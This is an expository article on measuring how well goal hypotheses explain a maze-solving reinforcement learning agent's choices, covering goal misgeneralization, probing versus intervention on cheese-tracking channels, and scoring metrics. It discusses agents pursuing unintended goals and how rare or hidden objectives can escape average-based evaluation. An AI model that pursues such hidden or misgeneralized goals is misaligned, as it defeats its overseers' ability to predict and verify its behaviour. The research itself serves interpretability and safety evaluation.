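# Explaining reinforcement learning agents' action choices with internal goal representations

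## The maze agent, its two goals, and what counts as explaining its choices

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) when it does well, and adjusts so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Programmers don't write the policy by hand, because training sets the numbers in the network that determine it. Even if we know what training rewarded, we can't be sure what the agent will do in a situation that training didn't cover.

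A natural way to explain an agent's behaviour is to name a goal. "It turned left because it is heading for the exit" counts as a goal hypothesis if it is precise enough to predict further turns. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for such a hypothesis. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent may miss a goal because it lacks the skill, and that an agent with some other goal may behave well for as long as this is useful. So researchers have also looked inside networks for goal representations, which are patterns of internal numbers that carry information about a target and influence whether the agent pursues it. They have found such patterns, but it is harder to establish how much of an agent's behaviour the patterns account for. Much of the early evidence on this question comes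 from one small agent that looks for cheese in a maze.

### The maze and the training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the task from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with randomly generated levels. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze, and a piece of cheese lies somewhere else. The mazes vary in size up to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. At each time step, the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put. The only reward is +10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode.

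They trained fifteen networks on this task. During training, the cheese for network *n* lay on a random free square within the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Most of the later research concerns the fifth network, whose cheese lay within the top-right 5×5. Each network trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million time steps.

The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which alternates between playing with the current policy and updating it. During play, a second output of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes actions that turned out better than this estimate more probable and those that turned out worse less probable, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so cheese that takes fifty extra steps to reach is worth about 5% less, which creates a mild pressure towards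 short routes.

### Inside the network

The network has 3.5 million parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the input pixels and the action probabilities, change from picture to picture. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. The network has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture.

Fifteen of the network's layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input, and each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of activations called a channel. Channels preserve the layout of the picture, so an activation near the upper left of a channel mostly reflects what is near the upper left of the maze. This makes the network unusually easy to inspect, because researchers can plot a channel next to the maze and look for a bright spot that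 moves when the cheese does.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a layer about halfway through the fifth network. The layer has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. They identified by eye eleven channels whose activations follow the cheese. These cheese-tracking channels are the maze agent's candidate goal representation.

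### When the cheese may lie anywhere

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent still navigates competently through mazes it hasn't seen before, but it doesn't always go to the cheese. Sometimes it passes the turning that leads to the cheese and continues towards the top-right corner, where the cheese was during training. Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 5,239 mazes that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The first two networks, which were trained with the cheese confined to smaller regions, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 at all.

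Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues a goal in new situations other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly.

One might object that heading for the corner is a habit and no goal at all. Psychologists have a test for this, which Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe: move the water in a maze, and if a rat with little training stops going to the old spot, count that as evidence of a goal representation. By that standard the corner-seeking looks habitual. On the other hand, no fixed sequence of moves would carry the agent to the corner of an unfamiliar maze. The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues turns on this second consideration. Take the path $\tau$ that an agent traced in a new environment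 and compare two accounts of it:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$, each with a prior weight $\eta$, and gives the probability of the path if something were pursuing one of those goals. The second runs over simple rules $d$ that map an observation straight to a move, and gives the probability of the path if it came from one of those rules. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. The definition worked as intended on artificial paths through a 20×20 grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that ran straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for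 the trained maze agent is based on observing its behavior.

Training allows this because, if the cheese always lies on the corner square, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn identical rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Adding a few mazes where the cheese lies elsewhere may not remove it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training that accepts any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be accepted. They also rebuilt the cheese maze and found that agents still misgeneralized under standard training, but did so less under a method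 that keeps seeking out mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the optimum.

The 5×5 agent does not fit this explanation perfectly. Its cheese usually lay a few squares from the corner, so an agent that walked to the corner and stopped would have missed most of its reward. A commenter on Turner, Mini and colleagues' post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an earlier account of the same research, makes this point and concludes that the network learned several goals, which different surroundings activate. That seems right, but a single rule such as "head for the top right, and divert to any cheese that is close" would also have earned nearly full reward in training, and it roughly matches what the agent does. Whether the description predicts the agent's next choice matters more than whether we call this one conditional goal or two goals.

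Other networks show the same phenomenon. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated a related result in CoinRun, a platform game. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right learned to run to the end of the level and ignore coins placed earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put maze agents through over 100 different training sequences and found that goals learned in an early stage can persist through a later stage that rewards something else.

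### The decision square

In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Each maze has at most one, because the mazes have no loops. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the old 5×5 region.

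The restriction matters for any claim to explain the agent. Suppose the routes to the cheese and the corner share their first thirty steps, and the agent then takes ten more to reach the cheese. The hypothesis that the agent is heading for the corner correctly predicts the shared steps, which are three quarters of the run, but it is wrong about which way the agent goes where the routes split, the only choice that distinguishes the two goals.

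### Three claims that come apart

The statement "The agent is pursuing the cheese, and here is where the network represents it" combines three claims: a goal hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, some feature inside the network carries information about the goal, and changing that feature changes the actions. Each can be true while the other two are false, as a single maze can show. In this maze, a corridor leads from the start to a decision square. The cheese is six squares to the right of that square, and the agent can reach the top-right corner by going up.

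If the agent turns right, it does what the cheese hypothesis predicted. But a network that discards all yellow pixels in its first layer and turns right at every fork would do the same, and it would contain nothing about cheese to find or alter. Testing more mazes would rule out that network, though subtler alternatives can survive many tests. In CoinRun, for instance, "run to the end wall" and "keep moving right" predict the same actions in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic in the same network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have chosen the wrong one.

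Suppose the agent goes up, towards the corner, while some channel shows a bright spot exactly where the cheese is. The hypothesis that the agent is heading for the cheese predicts the wrong turn. A probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations, would still easily recover the cheese's position. But if the later layers ignore that channel, overwriting it won't change the agent's action. Such information is easy to find in the network because the input image contains the cheese's position and the early layers can hardly avoid passing it on. The review *Use and usability* (2026) therefore distinguishes between information that is merely present in a system, information that could be used, and information that the system does use.

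Networks sometimes contain information that they don't use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Probes could read many task variables from the networks' activations, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had effects comparable to random controls. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. A probe could read the count from some late activations that no longer affected the answer, while some middle activations flipped the answer even though a probe could read little from them.

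The third claim can also hold on its own, as it does for the maze agent. The post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) examines channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. In mazes like those used in training, when the channel's total activation is above 30, the way to the cheese is almost certainly up. This no longer holds when the cheese is placed elsewhere than in training, but at decision squares where the activation was above 30, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, and this was usually not the way to the cheese. Another channel plays the same role for "right". When its activation was high outside training conditions, the agent went right in 98% of mazes, but the cheese lay that way in only 33%.

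At the fork where channel 121 is high, the agent goes up, so the cheese hypothesis is wrong about the action. In training, a high value signalled that the cheese was up, which is false in this maze. The channel may still be what sends the agent up. In the post's test of this, setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share of runs that found the cheese from 40% to 52%. At decision squares outside training, the channel often does carry information about the way to the corner. But that makes it a poor guide to the cheese, even though someone who had studied only training mazes would have thought it showed where the cheese was.

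*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A successful intervention shows that a component affects behaviour, but not which job it does. This distinction was at issue in a dispute about channel 55, one of the eleven cheese-tracking channels. Editing the channel can redirect the agent, and Turner and colleagues described it as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why it was not just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever circuitry draws the agent to a place that tracks the cheese, and that a channel marking the place belongs to that circuitry. The two interpretations predict much the same behaviour for a mouse in a maze, but the reader was worried about more capable agents with complicated plans, where editing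 a belief might have no dependable effect on what the agent does.

### What share of the choices?

The eleven channels track the cheese, and changing them changes some of the agent's actions, but this doesn't establish how many of its choices they account for. We can judge an explanation's completeness only relative to a measure, a set of situations, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score available without the explanation. In the 5,239 mazes, predicting that the agent always gets the cheese is right 71.4% of the time and requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so an explanation that scored 80% would add less than nine points. The ceiling is the best score any explanation could reach on the same data, and it can be below 100% because the policy is probabilistic. If the agent turns right at a fork with probability 0.7, even someone who knows the network completely will mispredict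 three turns in ten there.

The eleven channels and two goals probably don't fully explain the agent's choices. Moving the cheese itself redirects the agent more effectively than editing the channels does, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. In some mazes, the agent ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues admit that they first dismissed these runs as exceptions, before deciding that the agent's goals are richer than the two they had expected.

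## Scoring how well a goal hypothesis matches an agent's actions

Action agreement is the share of situations in which the agent takes the action a hypothesis predicts. We can measure it for the hypothesis that the agent is heading for the cheese because the mazes have no loops, so the hypothesis predicts a single action on every square. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) call the same quantity fidelity in *ReShap*, where they fit decision trees and regressions to game-playing networks and check how often the simple model and the network choose the same action.

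In open grids, several moves can be equally good. Arghal and colleagues, whose agent is a language model moving through a grid, count any optimal move as a match. This is fair to the agent, but it also raises the score for random moves. If the goal lies up and to the right across open floor, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so random moves match half the time.

"The action the agent takes" is ambiguous when the policy is probabilistic, because it can mean either the action the policy samples or its most probable action. If the agent turns right at a fork with probability 0.7, a hypothesis that predicts "right" matches 70% of the sampled actions but matches the most probable action every time. Agreement with sampled actions describes what the agent does, while using the most probable action makes 100% agreement always possible but treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

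For the maze network, a single forward pass gives all the action probabilities. A language model that reasons before it acts is harder to score because, after reasoning, it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, even if it might have chosen differently on another run. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated the probabilities from how often the model chose each action over repeated runs.

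### Floor, ceiling and normalised score

An agreement of 55% would be remarkable for predicting whether a share price will rise and terrible for predicting the motion of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue that accuracy means little until we know how well a naive rule would do and how well the best possible rule would do. These are the floor and the ceiling, and they give the normalised score:

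$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Fudenberg and colleagues compute this ratio from prediction errors and call it completeness. They estimate the ceiling with a lookup table that predicts the most common recorded response to each situation. In one application, they predicted which of three actions people choose in simple two-player games. A model of strategic reasoning closed 68% of the gap between random guessing and the lookup table in one set of games and 67% in another, although it got 49% of the choices wrong in the first set and 44% in the second. The lookup table was wrong 41% of the time on the first set and 34% on the second, while random guessing is wrong two thirds of the time on both. In a third set, where one action was clearly the best reply to a random opponent, the same model closed 97% of the gap. Completeness therefore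 depends on the situations chosen for the test as well as on the theory.

The choice of ceiling matters most when behaviour is noisy. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips, and then predicted the last flip from the first seven. The better of two psychological models had a mean squared error of 0.2492, against a baseline of 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The model closed less than half a percent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling if the ceiling is perfect prediction, but 14% if it is the lookup table.

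A lookup table needs many observations of each situation. We don't need a table for a neural policy, because the network outputs its action probabilities for any picture we give it. For an explanation that may use the whole picture, the ceiling on agreement with sampled actions is the policy's largest action probability, averaged over the tested situations. An explanation that uses less information has a lower ceiling. In the coin-flip data, a table that used only the number of heads closed 59% of the gap that the full table closed.

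The floor needs as much care as the ceiling. One agent that Qian and colleagues examined, trained on Ms. Pac-Man, took the same action throughout its recorded episodes. A rule that always predicts that action matches the agent 100% of the time, so the floor equals the ceiling and no goal hypothesis can score higher than the rule.

A hypothesis can also get a high normalised score because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly a theory fits made-up data, and *Theory as data compression* (2026) still treats the two as complementary. For example, the hypothesis "The agent goes to the cheese, except when it prefers the corner" fits every run that ends at either place. That fit counts as evidence for the hypothesis only if it specifies in advance when the exception applies.

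### Scoring probabilities instead of single actions

A hypothesis can also give a probability to each action. Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the agent's probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $q(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the hypothesis assigns. Two common measures of the mismatch are cross-entropy and total variation distance:

$$H(\pi,q)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log q(a\mid s),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-q(a\mid s)\big|$$

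Lower cross-entropy and lower total variation distance both mean a better match. Cross-entropy is how surprised someone who trusts the hypothesis would be, on average, by the agent's actions. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and an even guess between two actions scores log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Total variation distance is the amount of probability we would have to move between actions to turn the predicted distribution into the agent's.

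The table scores three hypotheses about an agent that turns right at a junction 70% of the time and left 30% of the time.

| Probability the hypothesis gives to "right" | Agreement with sampled action | Agreement with most probable action | Cross-entropy (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 100% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 100% | 1.39 | 0.29 |

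Action agreement gives all three hypotheses the same score. Cross-entropy favours well-judged confidence and heavily penalises overconfidence. For example, the hypothesis in the last row scores twice as badly as an even guess. If a hypothesis gives zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes, its cross-entropy is infinite. We therefore need to add some allowance for error to a hypothesis like "the agent always takes the shortest path to the cheese" before scoring it with cross-entropy. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average. Arghal and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also bounded and compares each distribution with the average of the two.

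### Forced moves

Moves that two goals share can give a wrong hypothesis a very high score. If the agent walks along a corridor for 19 moves and turns towards the corner on the 20th, the hypothesis that it was heading for the cheese still agrees with 95% of its moves. (If the junction came earlier, the hypothesis would lose more, because after the wrong turn it would keep predicting that the agent turns back.)

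Normalising helps only if the floor is sensible. If the floor is a random guess among the maze agent's five actions, which is right 20% of the time, the cheese hypothesis gets a normalised score of 94% even though it is wrong. A better floor is the rule "keep walking, and toss a coin at the junction", which is right 97.5% of the time on average. The cheese hypothesis scores −100% against that floor, and the corner hypothesis scores +100%.

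The maze agent shows a similar dilution. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the cheese-tracking channels with activations from other mazes and measured how far the action probabilities moved. The change averaged 0.88% over every free square in 30 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and 1.26% when its cheese was in a random place. In a test on decision squares in 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. The two tests used different measures as well as different squares, so the comparison isn't exact. But anyone who saw only the averages would probably conclude that the channels hardly matter. Mini and colleagues caution that the average does not distinguish many small changes from a few large ones at pivotal places.

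A general way of picking informative situations would help. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) picks states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This suits its purpose of showing people when an agent treats its choice as important, but in a maze it could pick out corridors, where the agent is nearly certain to keep walking whatever its goal. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) looks for states where the action probabilities under different candidate strategies differ most. These turned out to be branching points, like the decision squares in the mazes, and mostly came just before the agents committed to a strategy. A score from decision squares alone shows which goal fits the actions best there, but it doesn't describe the whole run, so it makes sense to report it alongside the score for the full run.

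### Goals that rarely show

Suppose an agent heads for the cheese in 99% of situations and pursues something else in the other 1%. If the cheese hypothesis correctly predicts the agent's actions in the 99%, its average agreement is at least 99%, and higher if the two goals sometimes lead to the same move. Someone who checks 100 situations at random has a 37% chance of seeing none in which the second goal is active, and a 5% chance with 300 situations. An objective that becomes active only under conditions the test leaves out doesn't lower the average at all. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence against a rare or hidden objective, even one that could do serious harm.

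In one experiment, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door for it to open. In these grids, 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal for reaching the goal square, and it got there in 98.9% of runs. Yet it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves headed towards the key. Some of those moves would have headed that way by chance, but the pattern still suggests that the agent was also mildly attracted to the key. Judged by the average alone, these moves would have looked like occasional mistakes.

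In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its share of optimal moves was slightly higher than in matching grids without a key (76.0% against 74.3%), even though it reached the goal less often (71.4% against 75.5%). Because both routes are optimal, a score that counts any optimal move as correct can't detect a preference between them. To find one, we have to compare the agent's behavior with and without the key.

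### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A goal alone does not fix the probabilities that cross-entropy needs, because agents with the same goal can be more or less reliable in pursuing it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, fill this gap. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and they turn this into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation has four steps:

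1. Choose a candidate utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that any policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. These maximum-entropy policies cover every level of competence and assume nothing else about the agent.
3. Take the one that best predicts the agent, meaning the one that gives the agent's actions the highest average log probability.
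4. Subtract the average log probability that uniform guessing gives to the same actions.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]\big)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the competence. At $\beta=0$ the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect pursuit of $U$. Negative values describe policies that avoid what $U$ favours. With several decisions in a row, the expected utility in the formula gives way to a value that also takes account of later choices, which the algorithm computes backwards from the last step. The score is then

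$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. To find the best $\beta$, the algorithm raises it while the agent earns more utility than the model policy does, lowers it while the agent earns less, and stops when the two are equal.

In a simple example, an agent reaches a two-way junction where the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and it takes the path to the cheese 80% of the time. With utilities of +1 for the cheese path and −1 for the other, the best-fitting policy has $\beta=\log 2$ and also takes the cheese path 80% of the time. Its average log probability is $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$ for uniform guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. An agent that always took the cheese path would score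 0.69.

The same behaviour thus scores 80% on action agreement, 60% when agreement is normalised between chance (50%) and perfect agreement (100%), and about 28% on the logarithmic score (0.19 out of a possible 0.69 nats). The 80% includes matches that guessing would have produced, which normalising removes. The 28% is lower again because it measures how much the hypothesis reduces our uncertainty about the next move, and an agent that strays one time in five is still fairly hard to predict. Logarithmic scores rise slowly near chance and steeply near certainty. If the agent took the cheese path 95% of the time, the normalised agreement would be 90% and the share of nats would be 71%.

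Both the 60% and the 28% are measured against perfect prediction. If the agent strays purely at random, no hypothesis can predict its actions more than 80% of the time. Measured against that ceiling, the cheese hypothesis has a normalised score of 100% and explains everything predictable about the agent. If the agent instead strays exactly when the cheese is far away, a better hypothesis could predict every action, and the cheese hypothesis would leave 40% of the gap open. The maze agent lies between these cases, since a regression on distances in the maze predicts some of its departures. Maximum entropy goal-directedness alone can't distinguish a noisy agent from an incomplete hypothesis, because it measures how strongly the behaviour points towards a goal, not how much of the behaviour the goal explains.

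Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a different ceiling. They score the reward an agent earns on a scale from random behaviour to the best result its own abilities would allow. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. To find the ceiling, they tested how accurately the model could estimate a height on its own, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of their own ceiling, often because they took too few measurements. This ceiling avoids one of the problems with judging goals from behaviour, because an agent doesn't lose points for lacking a skill.

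Doubling all the utilities leaves maximum entropy goal-directedness unchanged, because the best $\beta$ halves. An agent that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, although MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative in such cases. The total grows with the number of decisions, so scores from long and short tasks aren't directly comparable, and each step along a corridor adds to the score of any goal that lies ahead. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores if that move takes the agent to different regions.

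Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure gives odd results in some cases. In a maze without cheese, for instance, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse pursuing cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. The measure gives zero here, but they argue that zero is also the highest score available, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues claim only that the score measures how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

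### Several goals can fit the same actions

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because success became easier and so provided less evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as an agent that cared only about those squares would, so that narrower goal scored higher than the reward used to compute the policy.

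If we can choose the goal freely enough, every deterministic policy gets a perfect score, because we can always say its goal is to take exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utilities over outcomes, such as the agent's position, and not over actions. This removes the trivial answer, but many others remain.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much an agent's behaviour leaves open about its reward function even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes a reward $R$ into

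$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here the agent moves from square $s$ to square $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount per time step, and $\Phi$ is any function that gives each square a value (zero where the episode ends). If $\Phi$ is higher near the cheese, the agent gets a bonus for approaching the cheese and a penalty for retreating. Over a complete run, these cancel out except for an amount that depends only on the starting square, so the best route stays the same. However long we watched an agent in that maze, we could not tell whether it values only the cheese or also values getting closer to it in this way.

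An agent's actions can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, even if the agent makes random errors of the kind that $\beta$ describes. These errors do help resolve other ambiguities, because they show how much better the best action is, not just which action is best. If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour provides very little information about rewards in states it never visits.

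Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Someone who only wants to compute a good policy can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. But an observer who picked the wrong goal between the cheese and the corner would make wrong predictions once the cheese moved away from the corner. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much such uncertainty limits predictions in changed environments.

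Rajcic and Søgaard add that we can always make a goal more specific. For example, a mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese within the next few minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. That seems too strong when two versions of a goal predict different actions, because we can swap the cheese for another piece and see what the mouse does. Their conclusion is more convincing when the versions predict the same actions in every situation we could set up. *The Veto Variable* (2026) interprets a high score more modestly, as showing that the behaviour comes close to maximising some utility function, but not that this function is the agent's own.

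How well a goal fits an agent's actions also depends on the beliefs we attribute to the agent. According to a footnote in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), many combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which one a system really has. When the maze agent walks past the cheese to the top-right corner, we could say that it wants the corner, or that it wants the cheese and believes cheese is found in the corner. The second explanation is strained when the cheese is in plain view, but both predict the same walk to the corner.

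## Predicting whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner

The maze agent reaches the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that force a choice. If the agent responds to the layout, a few measurements of the maze should predict the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues tested this, and two of them, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, gave a fuller account in a 2023 post on the agent's behavioural statistics.

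### Eleven distances

After watching videos of the agent, the team guessed that it goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is close to the mouse and when the cheese or the mouse is close to the top-right corner. "Close" can mean close along the path or close in a straight line, and "the corner" can mean the single corner square or the 5×5 region where the cheese lay in training. They therefore measured both kinds of distance between five pairs of landmarks:

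- the cheese and the decision square
- the cheese and the corner square
- the cheese and the 5×5 region
- the decision square and the corner square
- the decision square and the 5×5 region

The eleventh feature was the distance of the cheese from the bottom left of the whole game grid. This is a cruder measure of closeness to the top right, because the position of the maze's corner depends on the maze's size.

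They fitted logistic regressions to the 5,239 runs that they had kept from the original 10,000. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_0+\sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent reaches the cheese, the $x_j$ are distances, and the $w_j$ are fitted coefficients. The regression predicts "cheese" when $p$ is above one half. The fit included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The team fit each regression on a random 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the accuracy over repeated splits (1,000 for the single-feature regressions and 2,000 for the six-feature regression).

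The regression makes one prediction per maze, so long corridors can't inflate its score the way they can with action agreement. But it predicts how the whole run ends, not which way the agent turns at the decision square. The "no cheese" outcome also includes runs that end at neither the cheese nor the corner.

Six of the eleven features beat the constant guess when used alone. The most accurate was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, at 77.5%, followed by the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square, at 77.3%. The straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese scored 76.1% and 75.4%. The path distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the region scored 73.2% and 73.5%. All six had negative coefficients, so the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were greater. The other five features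 scored between 70.8% and 71.3%, slightly worse than the constant guess.

Combining features helped considerably. The table gives the main results, with scores normalised between a floor of 71.4% and a provisional ceiling of 100%.

| Features in the regression | Accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "cheese") | 71.4% | 0% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% | 21% |
| Decision square to cheese, path and straight line | 75.9% | 16% |
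| Cheese to corner, straight line; decision square to cheese, path | 81.7% | 36% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line; decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.9% | 37% |
| All three of these distances | 82.4% | 38% |
| All six features that beat the floor alone | 84.1% | 44% |

Using three distances to predict the agent's choice reduces the errors from about 29 in every hundred mazes to about 18. This is enough to reject the idea that the agent goes to the cheese with the same probability in every maze, but more than half of the errors remain.

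Even the best predictor would score below 100%, however, because the agent samples its moves and may reach the cheese on one run through a maze and miss it on the next. The highest expected accuracy is the larger of the two outcome probabilities in each maze, averaged over mazes. If this ceiling were 90%, the normalised scores for three and six features would rise to 59% and 68%. The team recorded only one run per maze, so we can't determine the ceiling from their data. We could calculate it from the network's action probabilities on every free square, because the policy has no memory and the moves have fixed effects. The ceiling for an explanation that uses only distances is lower still if mazes with the same distances but different walls produce different behaviour.

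### When the features overlap

The accuracies show how well the distances predict the outcome, but not which distances influence the agent. A regression can't easily separate their effects because the distances are correlated. For example, the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so mazes where one is long and the other short are uncommon.

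A standard measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, which for feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j=\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of that feature's variance that the other features predict. A factor of 1 means no overlap, and the team treated anything above 4 as a warning sign. With all six features, the factors for the two straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and region were about 108, because each is almost a copy of the other. The remaining four ranged from 5.2 to 8.0. With only three features, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner had a factor of 1.05, and the two distances from the decision square to the cheese had factors of about 4.65. A factor of 4.65 roughly doubles the uncertainty in a coefficient.

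Overlap between features can even reverse a coefficient's sign. The path distance from the cheese to the corner has a negative coefficient alone but a positive one (1.142) in the six-feature regression. Peli and Alex therefore kept the features that predicted well alone and whose signs stayed the same when other features were added. Three passed this check: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. Peli and Alex also ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features and report a few sign flips for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and none for the other two. Mini and colleagues report none for any of the three. The two accounts also differ on the sign of one coefficient in the six-feature regression, the one for the straight-line distance from the decision square to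 the cheese (−0.523 and 0.523). In the three-feature regression, both accounts give negative coefficients for all three distances. Both accounts include a warning against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients.

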